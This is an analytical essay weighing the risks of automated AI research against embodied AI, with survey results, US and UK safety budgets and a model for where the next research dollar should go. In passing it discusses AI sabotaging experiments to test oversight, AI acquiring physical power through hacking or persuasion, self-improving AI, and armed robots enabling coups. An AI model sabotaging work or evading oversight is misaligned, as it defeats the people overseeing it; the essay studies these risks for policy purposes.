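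More recent polls mix the two risks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten US adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Either aim could involve robots, software or both. A truck driver in the article feared losing his job to self-driving trucks that would run day and night. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI harming people on its own, and even more worry about people using it to harm others.

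The World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (2017) describes a Royal Society survey in which Britons were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. People can easily picture a self-driving car, but few outside the field have any reason to think about who writes an AI company's training code. Governments can learn from such surveys what voters care about, but the surveys are weak evidence of how large each danger is.

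### Should AI research come first because it is upstream?

People who put AI-assisted research first often argue that it is "upstream" of other AI risks. One interviewee called recursive self-improvement "a superset worry", because it would improve every AI ability at once. The same research could lead to better hacking tools and military drone software. Specialists in robots partly agree. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many risks of embodied AI extend risks from AI without a body, and they expect robots to improve rapidly through software that depends less and less on human work.

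But a risk can contribute to all the others without deserving top priority. Suppose AI would otherwise kill 1,000 people, 100 of them through robots. A safety rule that halved the deaths from robots would save 50 people. A limit on automated research might reduce every kind of harm, but it would have to prevent more than 5% of all the deaths to save more people than that. Whether it could depends on how much of the harm comes from faster research and how well the limit works.

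Much of the harm would happen even if AI research slowed. Armies would still have the drones they already own, and a mechanic could still step into the path of a robot arm. Salib, who doubts that AI would want to improve itself, calls self-improvement one of many paths to catastrophe. He thinks even AI well short of superintelligence could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic.

The Delphi study offers some support for acting upstream, because its experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for nearly all the risks. Saeri and colleagues add that one safeguard in a general model can reduce many harms, while the people who use the model may act too late or on too small a scale. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help with bioweapons without changing how much of its own research it automates. These arguments therefore support making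 models safer in general, and they apply to automated research only as far as automation makes the models less safe.

Automated AI research could weaken many kinds of safety work at once by leaving less time for them. A car inspector, a hospital's IT staff and a biosecurity laboratory need different skills, but all of them need time to study a new model before the next one arrives. This is a better argument for putting automated research first than the claim that it comes earlier in the causal chain.

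This argument assumes that progress will be fast. One company researcher in the interviews expected change to be gradual and visible, and if that is right, institutions may be able to keep up. But they could fall behind even without an intelligence explosion. METR judges that the pace of progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled, and a law can easily take two years to pass.

### Secrecy, permanence and time

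A company can also automate research without telling anyone. That secrecy is a good reason for inspections, but it isn't evidence that the company is doing anything dangerous. If people treated a lack of public evidence as a sign of hidden danger, no evidence could change their minds.

Field argues that if progress slows down after all, preparation "will have cost us very little". That is true of confidential reports and better ways to measure AI progress. But a long pause could delay new medicines and help rivals catch up, and precautions with downsides like these need stronger evidence.

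Automated AI research could also do much more harm than robots, and the harm may be permanent. A 0.1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths, far more than robots have caused. It would be a mistake to rank the risks by this calculation alone, because nobody knows whether 0.1% is too high or too low, and anyone could use the same reasoning to put an invented disaster first. The risk from automated research is still worth taking seriously, because people can at least examine the steps that would lead to disaster, and the early ones, such as AI doing useful research, have already happened.

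Others have argued that there is plenty of time. *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, July 2025) urged policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent harms, partly on the grounds that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician. That claim is now out of date, because OpenAI's automated research intern already does such work.

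The article also argued that current methods may never produce general intelligence. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce it. But AI may not need general intelligence to automate AI research. A model could be very bad at running a school and still be very good at designing experiments. Brookings accepted that protective measures would become necessary as AI became more capable, so its reasoning now gives much less support for waiting.

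### Why Jeff Clune works on it anyway

Some people who take the danger of self-improving AI seriously are trying to build it. The computer scientist Jeff Clune recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to do this. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade, and gives three reasons for going ahead: the benefits outweigh the risks, somebody will build it anyway, and it can help make AI safer.

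Clune hopes that superintelligent AI could cure all diseases and give everyone enough food, clean water and education. These benefits are a reason to build it eventually, but they don't show that anyone should build it quickly. If the benefits would last 1,000 years, a one-year delay would lose about 0.1% of them, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a permanent disaster by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This calculation is a little unfair to people alive today, because some of them, such as children with leukaemia, may die during the delay.

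He argues that because self-improving AI is inevitable, people who care about safety should work on it. If it is inevitable, a careful developer may be better than a careless one. But even then, another well-funded company could add to the competition and bring the date forward. The argument can also be self-fulfilling, because if every talented researcher joins on the grounds that others will build it anyway, the technology arrives sooner than if some had stayed away.

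Clune's last and most practical reason is that he and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures, which developers can then correct. OpenAI similarly argues that automated research could help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. AI can help with safety research, but Clune's examples date from 2024 and 2025, before anyone had fully automated AI research. Developers can therefore benefit from automatic testing without building AI that designs its own successors.

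Clune's argument about whether to build self-improving AI doesn't conflict with putting its risks first. If he is right that it can't be stopped, making it safe becomes more urgent. His company gives him a financial interest in his conclusion, but he worked on self-improving AI and wrote about its dangers for years before he founded the company.

### Should embodied AI come first?

The case for putting embodied AI first starts with harm that has already happened. Perlo and colleagues want urgent action because robots can injure people directly, perhaps permanently. They describe an "alarming policy vacuum" in embodied AI safety. This description is too strong for cars and factory robots, which have many rules, but fair for autonomous weapons and humanoid robots in homes.

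Setting priorities by past harm is flawed because a new danger would always come last until it had hurt somebody. The record is also partly reassuring. Dozens of people have died in crashes that may have involved driver assistance, but Waymo's driverless cars seem to prevent injuries. Judging only by known deaths outside war, someone might reasonably decide that AI in machines needs good regulators but no great change in priorities.

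Supporters can reply that accident records let people learn which precautions work. If a regulator makes robots slow down near people, it can check whether injuries fall, but nobody can test a safeguard against permanent loss of control by waiting to see whether it happens. Being able to test precautions makes robot safety easier to work on, though it doesn't make the danger from robots any larger.

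The gap in how well the two risks can be tested is also smaller than it seems. Perlo and colleagues warn that current safety tests are a poor fit for robots that keep learning, because a robot's behavior could change after it passes. Companies can already test some of the safeguards on automated research. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal in which a company tells an AI to sabotage an experiment, then checks whether its normal oversight catches the sabotage. This test could give a very useful warning that oversight is failing, but it couldn't prove that the company would catch a more capable AI.

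A better argument is that an AI's bad decisions become dangerous when it has the physical power to carry them out. An AI with terrible goals can do far more damage with a missile battery than with a chessboard. So perhaps governments should worry less about how AI is made and more about what it is allowed to control.

The main objection is that AI can get physical power without robots, by hacking or getting people to act for it, so limits on machines would miss some of the worst cases. But people can refuse, which matters most in armies and police forces. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas armed robots would probably obey whoever controlled their software. Perlo and colleagues mention that embodied AI might one day help someone carry out a coup.

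The best reason to put embodied AI first is that armed robots could help a ruler seize power even if AI research never accelerated, and the law on autonomous weapons is especially weak. Faster research would still make these robots more capable, so the two risks are hard to separate here. But a government that focused only on AI companies could easily overlook the weapons in its own army.

### Should anyone rank them at all?

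A third group prefers not to rank the two risks, since a road safety agency and an office that oversees AI companies can work at the same time. A national ranking might even do harm if officials took "AI research first" as permission to neglect robots. This argument is convincing for agencies with a clear duty. An agency that inspects driverless cars should not stop because automated research might be more dangerous.

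The argument against ranking the risks is less convincing for people who must divide their time between them. A parliament can pass only so many laws in a year, and governments employ few people who understand advanced AI. If they refuse to rank the risks, news coverage may well set their priorities instead. That would probably favor the risks from embodied AI, because a video of a robot kicking a child can spread around the world in a day, while nobody can film a company gradually handing its research to AI.

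The best reply is to start with a balanced effort and agree in advance on which signs would justify changing the balance. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the use of AI to speed up AI research "an especially consequential field to watch". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to go further by identifying risk thresholds and deciding who should act when a system crosses one. The institute finds broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take.

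Field wants the US government to run its own test of the length of tasks AI can complete and to publish regular forecasts, so that Congress doesn't learn about a breakthrough from a press release. His interviewees suggested other signs, including an AI that trains a new model by itself, one that can write 10,000 correct lines of code, and companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use.

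Signs are only useful if somebody has promised to act on them. Field notes that AI has already passed some of the milestones his participants named, such as matching the best human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Governments were not obliged to respond, because nobody had tied a response to those milestones. The arguments about red lines also apply to signs, since a company might hide a sign or disagree about what it means.

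A sign must also come early enough to act on. Suppose a government wants rules in place before AI can complete research projects that take a person 40 hours, and the rules take two years to write. According to Field, the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every six months since 2019, though some analysts put the recent figure at four months. If the doubling time is six months, the government would have to start writing the rules when AI can complete tasks of two and a half hours. If it is four months, the government would have to start at about 38 minutes. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had reached two hours and 17 minutes by August 2025, so a government following this plan would have started by about the end of that year.

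The risks of embodied AI are usually easier to observe, because officials can count the robots in factories and the injuries they cause. It is therefore more reasonable to wait for evidence before moving staff to work on civilian robots. Autonomous weapons are the exception, because armies keep them secret, much as companies keep their best models to themselves, and the first clear sign of danger could come in a war.

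## Where should the next unit of research funding go?

A funder needs to know how much others already spend on each risk as well as how serious it is. The first researchers in a neglected field can take on its most useful questions, which leaves less useful ones for those who come later. The next grant may therefore do more good on the lesser risk if that risk is more neglected.

### Government spending

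For embodied AI, the clearest American funding figures are for cars. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists about $107 million for vehicle safety research in 2026, made up of $36.6 million in regular funding and $70 million in supplemental money. Much of this has little to do with AI, because it also pays for research on crash-test dummies, battery fires and drowsy drivers. The agency doesn't give a separate figure for automated driving. The true total may be lower, since $129 million of that year's supplemental funds went into general operations, and some of that may have come out of the research money. The 2027 request contains no supplemental money.

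The Department of Transportation also has a small centre for the safety of highly automated systems. Budget tables from the White House (2026) show about $4 million for it in 2026 and nothing in 2027. Neither figure covers factory robots, humanoids or weapons.

CAISI, the US government's main centre for testing advanced AI, has a much smaller budget than NHTSA's research programme. It received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from another government fund brings this to about $15 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that the $10 million was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

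Britain spends more. Its science department, DSIT, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October, the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that money covers three years, it will raise the institute's annual budget by two-thirds.

These sums are far smaller than what governments spend on building the technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the US administration has asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. In Britain, Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £400 million for army drones. A count of safety research funding should exclude this money, though some of the drone funding presumably pays for testing.

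### Charities and companies

Charitable funders pay for a good deal of AI safety research. The *AI safety funder bulletin* identifies Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as by far the biggest. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million to AI work in 2025, or 86% of its total. That figure is the midpoint between a low and a high count, which differ because some recipients work on several subjects.

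CAISI, the British institute and this one fund together spend roughly $130 million a year. That is slightly more than NHTSA's total for vehicle safety research, and it doesn't include the biggest donor. So research on advanced AI is not clearly less well funded than research on safe vehicles. The comparison is rough because it sets two countries and a charity against a single agency. We also can't tell how much goes to automated AI research, because none of the three totals separates that from work on, say, bioweapons or cyberattacks.

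Grants are also a poor measure of effort. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as you would expect from its roughly $1 million in grants. Much of the gap probably exists because AI companies fund a lot of this research themselves. A funder who looked only at grants would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone was working on interpretability.

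Company spending on safety is hard to count because safety work overlaps with product work. An accountant could reasonably call OpenAI's closer monitoring of Astra either safety spending or an ordinary running cost. Waymo's spending is similarly hard to classify because most of what makes its cars safe also makes them drive well.

### The case for $84 million

IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) treats this figure as a minimum and gives the number of staff as 184. Most of the money would pay for these staff, who would cost $64 million at about $350,000 each, including benefits and other costs. IFP adds 10% for overheads, then 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% of it for computing power.

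The computing budget, less than $6 million a year, looks too small. The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. The budget would cover that much use for fewer than ten people at CAISI. Companies might let CAISI use their models for free, but it would then depend on the companies it was testing.

IFP also estimated that a smaller CAISI, which could run basic tests but would do little with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million. The administration has requested a similar amount, $27 million, for 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million. He had proposed that amount in an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, and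 temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

IFP points out that the $84 million it recommends for CAISI is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The United States could therefore afford it, but the comparison doesn't show that the money would do more good there than elsewhere. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to this work as Britain does. That looks too high, though IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending about $7 trillion, so Britain's £66 million corresponds to about $350 million, which is still four times what IFP recommends.

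Only part of the $84 million would go to automated AI research. CAISI would also test whether models can help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and check foreign models for hidden backdoors. IFP mentions robotics among the fields where it expects AI to improve, so a larger CAISI might help with both risks.

### Why the larger risk may not get the next dollar

Suppose each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same amount of expected loss, say 5% of today's total. Going from $10 million to $20 million then does as much good as going from $1 million to $2 million, but costs ten times as much. If L is today's expected loss and S is current spending, the loss removed grows as 0.05 × L × log₂(S). The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, about 0.07 × L/S, so it is proportional to the expected loss divided by current spending.

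In a hypothetical case, automated AI research has an expected loss of 100 units of harm and robots have an expected loss of 10. Funders spend $10 million a year on making automated research safe and $500,000 on making robots safe. The expected loss per million dollars spent is therefore 10 for automated research and 20 for robots, so the next dollar does twice as much good in robot safety, even though robots account for a tenth of the expected loss that automated research does.

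Funders should split their total spending in proportion to expected losses, with ten dollars going to the risks of automated research for every dollar going to robot risks. The current ratio is twenty to one, so the next $500,000 should go to robot risks, where it would remove 0.5 units of harm, compared with 0.35 if it went to automated research. After that, funders should divide new money ten to one.

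The answer also depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose the expected loss of 100 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm. If spending stays the same and only that chance changes, the results are:

| Chance of disaster from automated research | Value of the next dollar for automated research | Value of the next dollar for robots | Best overall split |
|---|---|---|---|
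| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 10 to 1 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 20 to 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 50 to 1 |

If the chance is above 2%, the next dollar should go to work on the risks from automated AI research. Few people would claim to know the chance to within a factor of two, and a difference that small is enough to turn a clear preference for funding work on robots into a tie.

### Where the formula fails

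The formula makes the next dollar almost infinitely valuable when spending is close to zero, but $1,000 doesn't buy much research, and even $1 million pays for only about three technical staff at CAISI's costs. IFP describes its $26 million version as the smallest that would still contribute meaningfully. If that is right, the step from $15 million to $26 million may do more good per dollar than the first $15 million did, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

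The formula also assumes that money works equally well against both risks. If doubling spending removed 15% of the risk from automated research but only 5% of the risk from robots, the values in the invented case would be 30 and 20, and the next dollar would go toward reducing the risk from automated research. These percentages are guesses, and they affect the result as much as the probabilities do.

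Returns may also fall more slowly in some fields. IFP thinks that teams working on backdoors and resistance to manipulation could grow much larger before extra staff became less useful, because both are open research problems. For work like this, the formula gives too much weight to what others already spend.

Sometimes people are in shorter supply than money. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the government struggles to recruit experts who could easily earn more at a company. Higher pay would help CAISI compete for them. But if CAISI hired them from other safety groups, the total amount of safety research might hardly change.

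Finally, the loss and the spending have to cover the same risk. Dividing the deaths linked to driver assistance by NHTSA's whole research budget would make AI in cars look overfunded, because that budget covers every kind of vehicle. A funder should also count spending worldwide, because an American company can use a method that British researchers publish.

### Research that helps with both risks

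Some research would reduce both risks, most obviously work on making AI models harder to manipulate. A robot and a coding agent may run on closely related models, and a comment hidden in a file could mislead the agent much as an altered road sign can mislead a self-driving car. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces new funding for a group that does this kind of research. The group has found critical vulnerabilities even in superhuman AI systems, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to fool.

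Research on uncertainty could also help with both risks. If AI systems recognised when they were unsure, a robot could slow down and a research agent could ask a person to check its work.

It is unclear how much of this research would carry over from one kind of system to the other. Filters for harmful language work better on chatbots than on robots. Reviewers can hold a suspicious change to training code for an hour, but a robot arm near someone's head may have to stop in a fraction of a second.

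A shared project can be worth funding even if it is less effective against each risk than specialised work. In the invented case, specialised work is worth 20 per dollar on robots and 10 per dollar on AI-assisted research. A shared project that was two-thirds as effective against each risk would also be worth 20 per dollar, because two-thirds of 10 plus two-thirds of 20 is 20. A shared project that was more effective than that should be funded first. Funders could find out how effective shared projects are by asking researchers to test each method on both a robot and a research agent.

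Other problems are specific to one of the risks. Making a model impossible to trick won't stop a humanoid robot from falling on someone when its battery dies. NHTSA plans to study how to protect passengers in driverless cars with unusual seating, which has no bearing on how companies train AI. Fist and colleagues want two US research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to pay for technology that verifies how AI developers use their chips. That would help enforce an international agreement, but it wouldn't protect a mechanic working inside a robot cell.

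### Paying to settle a disagreement

Funders can also pay for research on how large the risks are. In the invented case, suppose half the experts put the chance of disaster from automated research at 0.2% and the other half at 3%. A funder with no reason to trust either group more would use the average, 1.6%. The next dollar would then be worth 16 if spent on reducing the risk from automated research and 20 if spent on robot safety, so the funder would choose robot safety.

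A study that showed which group is right would raise the average value of a research dollar from 20 to 25. If the answer is 3%, the funder would switch to automated research, where each dollar is worth 30. If it is 0.2%, the funder would stay with robots, where each dollar is worth 20. A funder whose budget is too small to change these values should therefore be willing to spend up to a fifth of it on such a study.

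A study is only worth paying for if it could change the decision. Experts split between 3% and 10% would disagree by more, but the money would go to automated research either way. An unreliable study may also fail to change the decision. If this one gave the right answer only 60% of the time, a result of 3% would raise the funder's estimate to just 1.9%. That is still below the 2% needed to switch, so the funder would choose robots whatever the study found.

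The dispute over r, the returns to software research, is a good candidate for such a study. Past records mix together the effects of research effort and computing power. A company could separate them by giving some teams more AI agents and others more computing power for a few months, then comparing their progress. Fist and colleagues call automated AI research and its risks understudied. They want companies to publish how much of their progress comes from computing power, from better algorithms and from better data. They also want to know how far companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones.

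Data on injuries per hour of work by humanoid robots are missing but would be fairly cheap to collect, because the robots can log their own working hours. Even a year of data from a few factories would be better than the manufacturers' assurances.

Other disputes may be impossible to settle in time. Experiments on today's models can't show for certain whether a much more capable AI would have harmful goals, and a three-year study of whether progress will accelerate could finish after the acceleration has happened. Partly because of this uncertainty, Fist and colleagues favour measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be safe. A larger CAISI is one example, because the government needs to understand AI in any case.

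But this approach can favour projects for their side benefits, even if they do little to reduce the danger. Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations include supplying more electricity for AI and making data centres easier to build. Both might help the economy, but they would also give automated researchers more computing power. A funder should first check that a project would make automated research safer, and only then count its other benefits.
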